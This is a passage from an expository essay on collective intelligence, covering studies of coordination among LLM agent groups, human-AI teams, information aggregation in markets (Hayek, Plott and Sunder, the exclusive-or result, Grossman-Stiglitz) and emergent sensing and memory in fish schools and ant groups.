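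GPT-4.1 groups were not significantly more successful under one prompt than another. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success alone, but groups did better when they had both (interaction coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). He interprets redundancy as alignment on a common goal and synergy as complementary roles, and suggests that a group needs both to do well.

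That seems plausible for this game, since the ten agents have to move towards the target together without all making the same move. The evidence is only suggestive, though. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, but not the levels of synergy and redundancy, so some other property of the groups could explain the relationship. Redundancy may also reflect shared feedback rather than a common goal, since all ten agents receive the same feedback and would respond similarly even if each were playing alone. A further analysis tested whether the third prompt improved performance by raising synergy, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

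Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each combination of model and prompt. The success rates were:

| Model | Rules only | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped every model at least slightly. Adding the instruction to think about others lowered success for three of the four models, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, tended to get stuck reasoning about how its search fitted with what the others might be doing. Riedl had to instruct it to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once.

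Some independent evidence supports the idea that groups need both overlap and difference. Kim and Abe (2026), in *Overlap and Topology Shape Synergy in Collective Knowledge Integration*, simulated people as partly overlapping networks of linked concepts. They merged the networks and counted the pairs of concepts connected by a shorter path than in any one person's network. The count was highest at intermediate overlap. With too little overlap, the networks had few places to join, and with too much, they had little to add to each other. However, this result is about merging networks, and the simulation did not include discussion between people.

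### One agent with the same budget

Ten agents use roughly ten times as much computing as one, so a group might beat a single agent just because it uses more computing. A fair comparison would give one agent the same facts and total amount of computing, which it could use for longer reasoning or for several attempts followed by a vote. Neither Li and colleagues nor Riedl made this comparison, and Riedl says he isn't trying to show that groups beat a single agent.

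A single agent would almost certainly win Riedl's game. If it could choose the total directly, it could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the remaining range each time. The game is hard only because ten agents have to produce the total without seeing one another's numbers. It is therefore useful for studying coordination, but it gives no reason to use ten agents instead of one.

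In the hidden-profile tasks, too, a single agent that reads all the facts is cheaper to run and more accurate than a group that has to discover them in conversation. This comparison is useful to a developer who can put all the information in one place, but less so when the information has to stay separate, for instance in records that different hospitals are not allowed to share. The realistic alternative to a group is then a single agent with part of the information, and discussion improved on that for most models.

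We should expect less from a group when all its agents have the same information. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance formula implies that averaging any number of copies reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent agents would. The same limit applies to one agent that answers repeatedly, so to beat it a group would need something besides repetition, such as different models or a discussion that corrects errors. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way of controlling communication in hidden-profile tasks, cites earlier work showing that deliberation can duplicate what a well-prompted single agent would do, or amplify errors that the agents share. At least for the groups tested here, no one has shown that a group does better than a single agent that uses the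 same amount of compute.

### People working with an AI

A person and an AI are less alike than two copies of a model, so their errors might be more independent. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), which Riedl and Rosas drew on, studied 667 participants. GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B raised them by 23.

These figures compare the pair with the person alone, so they would show an improvement even if people just copied the AI's answers. The improvement on questions the AI could not solve alone is more informative, and Riedl and Rosas estimate it at 0.80 on their statistical model's scale, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01. If that is the log-odds scale, as is usual for such models, an improvement of 0.80 would raise a 30% chance of a right answer to about 49%. People who gained more on the questions the AI could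 solve also tended to gain more on those it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), which is hard to explain if they were only copying.

It is less clear that the AI was unable to solve these questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested the same two models on 396 questions and found that their scores depended heavily on whether they had to reply with a single letter or could write out their reasoning. A conversation also gives the model several attempts, perhaps with a hint from the user. An AI that fails a question in one format may therefore be able to answer it largely unaided in another.

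Chang and colleagues also found that, in mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Users sometimes left out part of the question or phrased it ambiguously. They also caught some of the AI's mistakes, which helped more with Llama because it made more of them. As a result, the 25-point gap between the two models shrank to 9 points when people used them directly, and to 5 when people first tried each question themselves.

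*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI alone was right on 68.9% of 1,886 items, and combining its judgements with people's raised this to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for deciding whom to trust would have been right on at most 77.8%. The researchers' rule relied on confidence and mostly failed to identify those items.

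## How prices combine what traders know separately

People in a market buy and sell without voting or explaining themselves, and their trades change prices. Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that this lets an economy use facts that no single person could collect.

His example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. A few people hear about it directly and change what they buy or sell. The price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of users who don't know why start to use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the adjustment spreads well beyond tin.

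A user learns from the price how much harder tin has become to get, but not where the shortage arose, or whether supply fell or demand rose. Hayek counts this as a strength, because most users don't need those details to decide how much tin to save. In the minimal sense of knowing, the market as a whole knows that tin is scarcer, since users would have gone on buying as before if the mine had stayed open. It doesn't know why, because either cause would have led to the same behaviour.

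Sometimes the cause does matter. A manufacturer might redesign a product if the mine has run out of ore, but wait if the miners are on strike for a week. Today's price doesn't distinguish between these cases, although a price for delivery next year might.

In arguing against central planning, Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns passing local circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Reporting such facts to a planning office as statistics means lumping together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. A planner would therefore have to leave many decisions to people on the spot. They would still need some summary of what was happening elsewhere, and prices provide one.

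Computers have weakened the point about statistics, since an office today could receive records of individual ships and machines. They help less with facts that a person would think to mention only when an opportunity came up. The tin story is an illustration rather than evidence, and a few people in it know about the shortage from the start, so the price only has to spread what they know. Arriving at a fact that nobody in the market knows is harder.

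### Working out a value that no trader knows

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490 francs, and its true value is 50. An experimenter tells half the traders that it is not worth 240 and the other half that it is not worth 490. Together, the two clues imply that it is worth 50, so the traders have distributed knowledge of its value, but no trader knows it alone. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) explain how trading could reveal the value in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*.

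A trader with the clue "not 240" knows the asset is worth either 50 or 490, and values it at the average, 270. A trader with the clue "not 490" knows it is worth either 50 or 240, and values it at 145. Traders who value the asset at 270 therefore buy from those who value it at 145, and we would expect the price to rise towards 270.

A trader with the clue "not 50" would value the asset at 365 and keep buying above 270. Nobody buys above 270, so nobody has that clue. If 50 were false, half the traders would have received it, because the experimenter always rules out both false values. The asset must therefore be worth 50, and the price should fall to 50.

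To reason this way, traders have to know what the asset can pay and how the experimenter hands out clues, and they have to treat the absence of a bid as evidence. A trader who sees no bids above 270 might just as reasonably conclude that the others are cautious or short of cash. If the reasoning succeeds, every trader learns the asset's value, much as the plotter on the Palau learns the ship's position.

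To test whether prices combine what traders know separately, researchers compare full revelation, in which the price reflects all the traders' clues, with two simpler models. In one, traders rely on their own clue and learn nothing from the price, so the price settles at the highest private valuation. In the other, traders pay only what they are certain to get back.

| True value | Clues | Full revelation | Own clue only | Certain payoff only |
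|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | not 240, not 490 | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | not 50, not 490 | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | not 50, not 240 | 490 | 365 | 240 |

The full-revelation and certain-payoff models predict the same price when the asset is worth 50 or 240. A correct price in those cases could therefore come from very cautious traders who have learned nothing from one another. The only value for which all three models predict different prices is 490.

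### Success in the laboratory, and a failed replication

Plott and Sunder reported the classic experiment in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1983, final version published 1988). They ran eleven markets, each with eight or twelve students who called out offers to buy and sell over a series of short trading periods. The clues worked as in the example, but the markets had three different designs.

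In one design, every trader received the same payment from the asset, and prices came close to fully revealing the asset's value as traders gained experience. In a market where the asset could be worth 50, 240 or 490, the average price was 291 the first time it was worth 490, and 449 the fourth time. In another market with the same possible values, the true values in the last five periods were 240, 240, 50, 490 and 490, and the average prices were 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489. Neither simpler model predicts a price near 489.

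In another design, the same asset paid different traders different amounts. In one such market, it paid some traders 70, 130 or 300 francs, depending on which of three states was true, and paid others 230, 90 or 60. Nobody knew anyone else's payments. The full-revelation model predicted prices badly in this design. A high bid could mean that the bidder had a favourable clue or just that the asset paid that bidder more, and the other traders could not tell which.

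The last design kept the different payments but replaced the single asset with three contingent claims, each of which paid only if one particular state was true. Prices again came close to fully revealing the traders' combined information. Half the traders know that a given false state is impossible, so they will sell its worthless claim at any positive price. A collapse in the claim's price is a fairly clear sign to the other traders that someone has ruled out that state.

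Economists relied heavily on these results, including to argue for using markets inside companies to make forecasts. But the successes came from only five markets. In all five, actual prices were closer on average to the predictions of the full revelation model than to those of each simpler model, with a p-value of 0.031 (1/32), the smallest the test can give with five markets.

Corgnet and colleagues therefore repeated both successful designs with four times as much data. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 144 students, and used the original sequence of true states. The person running the auction did not know which prices the full-revelation model predicted. Like Plott and Sunder, they judged the models by the last period in which each state occurred, when traders were most experienced.

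The full-revelation model did not predict prices better than both simpler models on any of the three measures, and on average distance it did significantly worse than the model in which traders use only their own clue (p = 0.048). In the seventh period of one contingent-claims market, for example, the claim on the true state was worth 230 francs to the traders who valued it most. Its average price was 215 francs in the original experiment but 98 in the replication. A worthless claim traded at 1 franc in the original and 67 in the replication.

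Full revelation had a few successes. In the markets where everyone received the same payments, it predicted the distribution of profits better than either rival. But it predicts that everyone in those markets earns the same, and Corgnet and colleagues note that a model in which nobody trades would have predicted that equally well. Traders who had taken part in an earlier session did no better.

In a follow-up, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) combined the two designs by having traders deal in contingent claims that paid every holder the same. This time they found robust evidence that prices reflected the pooled information. The combination plausibly helps because it removes both sources of confusion, since each claim concerns a single state and nobody has a private reason to value it more than anyone else does.

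*Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zhou, 2025) extends this in a more recent experiment that splits the informed traders between two markets. Both markets trade claims on the same three states, X, Y and Z, and the claims pay every trader the same amount. Suppose the true state is Y. Traders in the left market know that it isn't X, traders in the right market know that it isn't Z, and neither group can see the other's prices. The only link is a group of intermediaries who can trade in both markets but start with no clue about which state is true. If they see the price of X claims fall in the left market and the price of Z claims fall in the right, they can infer that the state is Y, and their trades can convey each group's information to the other market.

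Prices in both markets came to reflect the true state once traders had some experience. With six intermediaries between two groups of four informed traders, the intermediaries caused much of the price movement. With only two intermediaries, convergence was about as fast, but the informed traders seem to have learned more from signals other than completed trades. The two intermediaries also earned more than the informed traders, despite starting with no information. The experiment favoured this convergence by using few states, free clues and repeated practice, but it shows that prices can combine clues that no single market contains.

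### A security whose price never moves

Even with perfectly rational traders, some facts can stay out of the price. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2004) studies a simple model in which each of *n* traders privately holds one bit. A security pays $1 if a known rule, applied to all the bits, gives 1, and nothing otherwise. In each round, every trader bids what they expect the security to pay, and the price is the average of the bids. Everyone sees the price, rules out any combination of bits that would have led to a different price, and bids again.

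Suppose two traders each hold one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the security pays 1 if at least one bit is 1. Anne holds 0, so she bids 0.50. Bill holds 1, so he knows the security will pay and bids 1. The price is the average of the two bids, 0.75. Anne can work out from the price that Bill bid 1, so both bid 1 from the next round onwards.

Now suppose the security pays if exactly one of the bits is 1. This rule is exclusive-or, whose information is pure synergy, so knowing one bit doesn't change the odds. Anne and Bill each bid 0.50 whichever bit they hold. Neither learns anything from the resulting price of 0.50, so it never changes, even though their two bits together determine the payout.

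Feigenbaum and colleagues prove exactly which yes-or-no rules are safe from this. They are the weighted threshold functions, which give each bit a fixed weight and pay when the weighted total reaches a cut-off:

f(x) = 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 1.

For these rules, the price reaches the true value whatever probabilities the traders start from, but for any other rule, some starting probabilities leave the price stuck before it gets there.

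The proof assumes, for contradiction, that trading has stopped at a price strictly between 0 and 1. All traders must then expect the same payout, and no trader's own bit changes the odds that the security pays. Each bit is therefore 1 equally often whether or not the security pays, so the weighted total has the same average in both cases. But the total is at least 1 when the security pays and below 1 when it does not, so the averages must differ, and trading cannot have stopped at that price. Trading finishes in at most *n* rounds because every informative price gives the traders one new linear equation in the *n* bits.

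A majority vote is a weighted threshold function, and so is AND, with a weight of one half on each bit. Exclusive-or is not, because if we place the four combinations of two bits at the corners of a square, a security based on exclusive-or pays out at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two. The toy network needed its extra layer of units for the same reason. The price gets stuck when no trader's private information changes what that trader expects. Synergy alone does not cause this, since AND also has synergy on most measures.

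The failure also depends on exactly even odds. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 0.51, a trader who holds 1 bids 0.49, and a trader who holds 0 bids 0.51. The price is 0.49 if both bits are 1, 0.51 if both are 0, and 0.50 if they differ, so in theory a single round reveals the answer. But this works only if traders can rely on a difference of one cent. Feigenbaum and colleagues assume perfectly precise prices, and in a real market a few careless trades would hide the difference.

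They also assume that traders bid honestly and treat every round as the last. A trader with valuable information might instead hide it for a while, or mislead the others and profit later. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, allows for this and finds a similar boundary. He calls a security non-separable if, for some starting probabilities, every trader expects the same value *v* whatever their private information, although the true value may differ from *v*. All other securities are separable. The price of a separable security converges in every equilibrium to the value implied by the traders' pooled information. For any non-separable security, this fails for some starting probabilities and some equilibrium.

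One of Ostrovsky's two market models uses a scoring rule. An automated market maker publishes a forecast, and traders take turns replacing it. Each trader is paid for any improvement in accuracy and pays for any loss. If the penalty is the square of the error, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 for a security that ends up paying 1 reduces the penalty from 0.25 to 0.01, and so gains 0.24. If the forecast for a separable security settled at the wrong value, some trader might hold information that made a further change profitable, and would eventually make that change. With exclusive-or at even odds, no trader expects to gain by moving the forecast away from 0.5.

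We could fix the exclusive-or market by adding a security that pays on Anne's bit alone, because her bids on it would reveal the bit. In general, though, the number of securities needed to cover every combination of *n* bits grows exponentially with *n*. Thirty bits have over a billion combinations.

Contingent claims are separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts that markets in them will succeed, but Corgnet and colleagues failed to replicate that success. The theorem assumes ideal reasoners, and their traders were students with a whiteboard and a calculator. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) also show that prices of separable securities can fail to reveal the pooled information if some traders are unsure what odds to start from and dislike that uncertainty. The result can then depend on the market maker's opening price, and their experiment with prediction markets supports this.

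### Evidence from prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. Observers usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability. The University of Iowa has run such markets on elections, and companies including Google and Ford have used them for internal forecasts.

Researchers usually test these markets by checking whether events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time. According to *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026), early work by Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices track probabilities well on average. The same review cites Charles Manski's warning that prices mix beliefs with attitudes to risk. Someone who pays only 55 cents for the contract may think the event has a 55% chance, or may think it has a 60% chance and dislike gambling.

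But a market can be well calibrated without pooling what its traders know. An exclusive-or security that always trades at 50 cents and pays half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its price contains none of the traders' information. To measure pooling, we have to know what the traders knew privately, and we rarely know that outside the laboratory.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Page and Siemroth that measured how much of traders' information prices included in 664 experimental markets from five earlier studies. Prices included almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. Groups in the hidden-profile experiments also mentioned shared facts far more than unshared ones, though the reason may be different in markets, since they pay people for acting on what only they know.

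*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices at random in 817 prediction markets, and the effect was still present 60 days later. The random changes carried no information about the events, so traders who were keeping prices in line with what they knew should have reversed them. The lasting effect may have been small, but it suggests that traders sometimes treat an uninformative price as a guide or don't find it worth correcting.

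Pooling may also explain less of the accuracy of prices than it seems to. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reviews studies of the Iowa markets and of laboratory versions of them, which found that accuracy often depends on a small group of "marginal traders" who correct the biases of everyone else. People who are willing to trade more have more influence on a market price, whereas an average of guesses counts every guess equally. If a few well-informed traders set the price, the market mostly spreads what they already know, and a forecaster who could identify them might do as well by asking them.

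### Who pays for the information?

Traders in laboratory experiments get their clues for free, but outside the laboratory somebody usually has to spend time or money to find things out. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the resulting paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose it costs $10 to find out what an asset is worth. If the price always reflects everything anyone has found out, people who spent nothing can learn the answer from the price and trade on the same terms as people who paid, so nobody has a reason to spend the $10. But if nobody does, the price has nothing to reflect, and anyone who did the research could profit from it.

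Their solution is that prices reveal information only partly. In their model, random changes in the supply of the asset also move the price, so an uninformed trader can't tell whether a rise reflects good news or a shortage of sellers. Some traders pay for research and earn more from trading than those who don't. The number who pay settles where the extra earnings equal the cost of the research. When research becomes cheaper, more traders do it and the price becomes more informative, but the price never reveals everything as long as research costs something.

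The paradox matters less for the kind of knowledge Hayek emphasised. A shipping agent learns about half-empty ships in the course of ordinary work, and doesn't need a trading profit as a reason to learn about them. The paradox also matters less when somebody subsidises the market. The market maker in Ostrovsky's scoring-rule model expects to lose a limited sum to traders who improve the forecast.

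Letting traders buy information can help even with the exclusive-or problem. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) allow traders to buy extra signals in every period. They show that as the cost of these signals falls, the prices of nearly all securities come to reflect the pooled information, whatever the traders knew at the start. If Anne can cheaply learn something about Bill's bit, she no longer values the security at exactly 50 cents and has a reason to trade.

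### Traders who choose at random

Some of what a market achieves may come from its rules rather than its traders' intelligence. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this in 1993, in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. They replaced people with programs that made random bids and offers but could not buy for more than the good was worth to them or sell for less than its cost. These markets achieved close to 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets with human traders. Without that restriction, they achieved much less.

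The goods therefore went mostly to the buyers who valued them most, although the programs had no information about who those buyers were and were not designed to seek a profit. This emergent skill came from the trading rules and the ban on losses.

In *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued that efficiency is too easy a test. Gode and Sunder had also reported that random traders' prices moved towards the competitive level, where supply equals demand. Cliff and Bruten showed that this happens only when the supply and demand curves have certain shapes, and that in other markets the prices stay well away from that level.

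A market can be efficient even when its prices are wrong. Suppose ten buyers each value a good at $150, and five sellers each have one unit that cost them $50. Buyers are competing for too few units, so the price should rise to $150. Random traders will instead trade at prices scattered between $50 and $150. Each trade still produces a total gain of $100, however the buyer and seller split it, so the market is perfectly efficient once all five units have been sold. Cliff and Bruten found that traders needed at least a simple way of learning in order to reach the right price, and they designed programs that adjust their profit margins in response to other traders' bids and offers.

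Gode and Sunder's result also doesn't extend to pooling clues, because each of their traders already knew what the good was worth to them. Suppose random traders traded the asset worth 50, 240 or 490 when its true value was 50. A trader with the clue "not 490" would refuse to sell below 145, and a trader with the clue "not 240" would refuse to sell below 270. No trade could take place below 145, however long the market ran. The price can fall to 50 only if traders change their valuations after watching what others do or fail to do.

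## How animal groups sense and remember what no member does

A market price can at best combine the clues that individual traders already have. Some animal groups can detect things even when their members lack such clues. A school of golden shiners, small North American fish that prefer shade, can follow a moving patch of darkness even though a single shiner can hardly tell which direction it is in.

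### How a school turns towards the dark

To find the gradient, the direction in which the light changes most steeply, something has to compare the brightness in at least two places. A shiner responds mainly to the brightness where it happens to be. Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013), in *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups*, trace the school's ability to two habits of the individual fish. It swims faster in light than in shade, and it stays near its neighbours. In their model, speed rises in a straight line with brightness:

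s = s_min + L(s_max − s_min),

where L runs from 0 in the dark to 1 in full light.

Suppose the slowest speed is 2 centimetres per second and the fastest is 10. Two fish swim north side by side, with the dark to the west. The western fish is in dimmer light (L = 0.25) and swims at 4 centimetres per second, while the eastern fish (L = 0.75) swims at 8. After a second the eastern fish is 4 centimetres ahead. Its neighbour is now behind it and to the west, so it turns west to stay close. The western fish turns east for the same reason, but swims at half the speed. If each heads 30 degrees off north, the eastern fish moves west at 4 centimetres per second and the western fish moves east at only 2, so the pair drifts towards the dark.

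In a larger school, fish also bunch up in the shade, where they swim slowly, so a fish that heads for its neighbours is more likely to be heading for the shade.

The speed rule makes even a lone fish spend longer in the dark, because the fish slows down there. But the rule doesn't steer the fish, so it can't follow the dark patch when the patch moves. Biologists call a change of speed with local conditions *kinesis*, and directed movement along a gradient *taxis*. In *Collective sensing and intelligence in animal groups*, Berdahl sums up the result as kinesis plus social interactions producing emergent taxis.

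To test schools under difficult conditions, Berdahl and colleagues projected a moving dark patch onto a tank and added smaller patches of shade that wandered at random. They tested groups of one to 256 fish. According to Princeton University's *The effective collective*, lone fish and small groups became disoriented, but tracking improved greatly once a group covered a large enough area. This fits the mechanism, because the two sides of a narrow school get almost the same light and so swim at nearly the same speed, while the light differs more across a wide school.

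The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Sensing* reports that individual shiners were largely unable to detect the gradient in groups of any size. This counts against the many-wrongs hypothesis, biologists' name for another explanation of why larger groups do better. The hypothesis requires each fish to estimate the gradient, however poorly, so that the errors cancel in the average.

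*The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* (Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2015) describes the fish as responding weakly to gradients, but its simulation shows that a group can do without even a weak response. The simulated animals never changed heading because of the resource they were looking for, while their speed, their sensitivity and the range of their social attraction were free to evolve. Populations that could evolve social attraction ended up over five times as fit, on average, as populations that could not. When there were two patches of the resource, the animals divided into groups that matched the patches in size, although none of them could measure a patch or tell how many there were.

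### Telling a school's ability from a fish's

In *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018) repeated the light experiment with shiners and with rummy-nose tetras, a smaller fish from the Amazon basin. They filmed groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 fish, with five five-minute trials for each group size in each species.

They also measured what the individual fish were responding to. For each fish, they calculated one arrow pointing towards its neighbours within seven body lengths and another pointing down the light gradient. They then averaged the cosine of the angle between the fish's acceleration and each arrow. This average is 1 if the fish always accelerates along the arrow and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

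Shiners followed their neighbours. When many neighbours lay in a consistent direction, a shiner's acceleration lined up with them much better than with the gradient, and a steeper gradient made no clear difference. Tetras' accelerations, by contrast, lined up better with the gradient than with their neighbours, especially where the gradient was steep.

A fish that only follows its neighbours may still appear to follow the gradient, because its neighbours are often on the darker side. But its movements should then follow its neighbours more closely than the gradient. The tetras' movements did not, which is good evidence that they sense the gradient themselves.

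Both species found the dark, and the tetras were better at it. We therefore can't tell from a school's performance whether the ability belongs to the school or to its members, and a high score could even be evidence against a group-level ability. To find out, we have to identify what each fish responds to or test it without its neighbours. We would expect a lone tetra to still turn towards the dark and a lone shiner to mostly fail to.

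Puckett and colleagues did not reproduce one part of the original result. Their shiners did no better in large groups than in small ones (p = 0.176). The researchers attribute this to the dark spot staying the same size, which forces some members of a large school to swim outside it however well the school tracks it. At the density they measured, 128 shiners fill a circle about 41 centimetres in radius, and the spot faded out over a distance of about 38 centimetres. These schools scored close to the maximum possible for their area. Puckett and colleagues expect that large groups would have an advantage with smaller fish or a larger spot.

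This is convincing for the largest schools but less so for the others. Sixteen shiners fill a circle of only about 14 centimetres, so lack of room can't explain why schools of 32 did no better than schools of 16. The fish were 8% longer than Berdahl's, which makes a school about 17% larger in area, but that seems too small a difference to hide a dramatic effect. The choice of group sizes may matter more. Berdahl and colleagues started with single fish, so any improvement between one fish and 16 would show up in their experiment but not in the later one.

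Puckett and colleagues also simulated fish that combine both kinds of information, and varied how much weight the fish gave the gradient. More weight improved tracking in schools of every size, but large schools gained less than small ones. With too much weight, the schools broke up.

### A direction of motion as a memory

It is usually hard to tell whether a group is cleverer than its members, because they face different problems. For example, no one can give a neuron the same task as a brain. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* therefore proposes puzzles that researchers can build at any scale.

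Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and people a puzzle in which they had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by narrow slits. The load fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, long end first, does not lead to a solution. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, which took the load for food and tried to carry it to their nest. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. The researchers scaled the maze and the load to match.

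Large groups of ants did much better than small groups or single ants. In the blog post *My Notes on*, Giancotti reads from the paper's charts that very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always solved it eventually.

An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds she stops leading and pulls in whatever direction the load is moving at the point where she holds it. Dreyer and colleagues built a simulation on this short rule, and it performed nearly as well as real ants.

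A simplified calculation shows why larger groups of ants keep a load moving in the same direction for longer. Suppose that at each moment every ant has a 70% chance of pulling the way the load is already going and a 30% chance of pulling the opposite way, and that the load goes with the majority. Seven ants will reverse it about one moment in eight, and eighty ants less than once in ten thousand moments. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, except that this majority preserves the previous direction whether or not it was a good one. The real effect is probably stronger, because ants in larger groups also align more closely with the motion. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025) describes a similar change with a hinged load, which moved erratically when two to four ants carried it and in a more orderly way with larger groups.

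A steady direction helps large groups of ants in the maze. When they run into a wall, their load slides along it until it reaches an opening, much as a person can get through some mazes by keeping one hand on the wall. Sometimes the load leaves the wall and hits it somewhere else, which stops the ants from going in circles. Small groups wander at random and get stuck in dead ends.

Dreyer and colleagues call this short-term memory, and in the minimal sense it is. If the load had been moving left a moment ago instead of right, the same ants at the same spot would now carry it left. Yet no ant has to remember which way the load was going, because each follower responds to the motion she feels now. Carriers also constantly let go and others replace them, as *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes, so a direction can outlast the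 ants who set it. Individual ants do know other things that the group uses, such as where the nest is. The group's memory of direction disappears as soon as the ants stop pulling, whereas a brain can keep a memory in its connections for years.

In *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants* (2025), the biologist Tomer Czaczkes, who did not take part in the study, welcomes it as the discovery of "a collective memory built into the interaction patterns of the ants". The load is like a rolling ball up to a point, since both keep their direction, and this could make "memory" seem too grand a word. But a ball keeps going because of its mass, whereas the load keeps going because the ants respond to its motion, and a newcomer with better information can sometimes turn it.

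In 2026 the same laboratory tested how much of the ants' behavior simple physics could explain. Popular Science reports that the researchers gave ants mazes of varying difficulty and kept the weight per ant constant, so that large groups had no advantage in strength. Nearly all group sizes managed the easy mazes, and so did a simulation that in effect tilted the maze and shook it. Large groups were far more efficient on the hard mazes, where the simulation had to be modified to imitate a load with many separate carriers. According to iDNES.cz's *Mravenci potvrdili rčení víc hlav víc ví*, no single set of simulation parameters matched the ants on all five puzzles, though the ants apparently used the same rules throughout.

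Interaction explains only part of the ants' success in carrying loads. They also pool what different ants have found. Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, scattered small cubes between a load and the nest. Single ants could fit between the cubes, but the load could not. Ants from up to 10 centimetres away joined the carriers and steered them towards possible ways round. In moderately dense mazes, a simulated load that sensed only what it touched did worse than the ants, and one that could sense obstacles up to 10 centimetres away did almost as well.

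When ants carrying a load together meet an obstacle, the load often swings from side to side until it gets round. The swings come from a conflict between ants that pull towards the nest and ants that go along with the current motion. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) shows that the load would not swing this way if every ant knew the way to the nest and the load followed their average pull.

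*Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information*, a 2026 study of homing pigeons, uses "collective memory" differently, for any case in which larger groups retain learned solutions better than smaller ones. A flock could meet that definition if each bird remembered a different part of the route and the flock pooled those memories. No ant, by contrast, remembers any part of the load's past direction.

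### Why people did worse in groups

People were better than ants at the puzzle on average, and Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person finds it easier than a big group of ants does. But people gained little or nothing from working in groups. By Giancotti's reading of the charts, about 60% of people working alone solved the puzzle within 13 attempts, compared with about 75% of groups that could talk and about 17% of groups that could not.

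The groups with restricted communication were in much the same position as the ants. They wore surgical masks and sunglasses, could not speak or gesture, and could influence one another only by pulling on the load. Meters in the handles recorded each person's force. A few people pulled first, the load moved in the direction most of them were pulling, and everyone else quickly joined in.

This works for ants because no ant has a plan of its own to abandon. A person may well see that the obvious move will fail, but can't explain an indirect plan by tugging on a handle. If people mainly want to agree, they will naturally choose the move they think the others are most likely to pick, which is the obvious one. If all 26 members see that this move will fail, but each expects the other 25 not to see it, they will all pull the wrong way, and the group will act on less than any member knows.

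Dreyer and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation. The meters recorded what people did, not what they believed. The researchers also mention a simpler cause, that someone holding one corner of a large load can't see the whole maze.

Groups of people who could talk discussed for tens of seconds before moving, and chose less obvious moves. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that they still performed about as well as their average member and worse than their best one. Talking apparently did not help them work out whom to follow.

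### Real groups and virtual groups

Eighty ants with one load get no more attempts than one ant with one load, whereas in many other experiments each extra member adds an attempt. If an animal has a 20% chance of solving a problem alone, at least one of four animals will solve it 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), even if they work in separate rooms. In such experiments, larger groups may solve more problems only because they are more likely to include a good solver.

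To rule this out, researchers can test animals alone, pool their scores into a "virtual group" and compare it with a real group of the same size. Sehner, Willems and colleagues (2022), in *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, made this comparison with 25 captive monkeys from seven family groups. The monkeys had to get food out of four devices of increasing difficulty. The hardest required removing a stick, pulling a slider and then pulling up a string.

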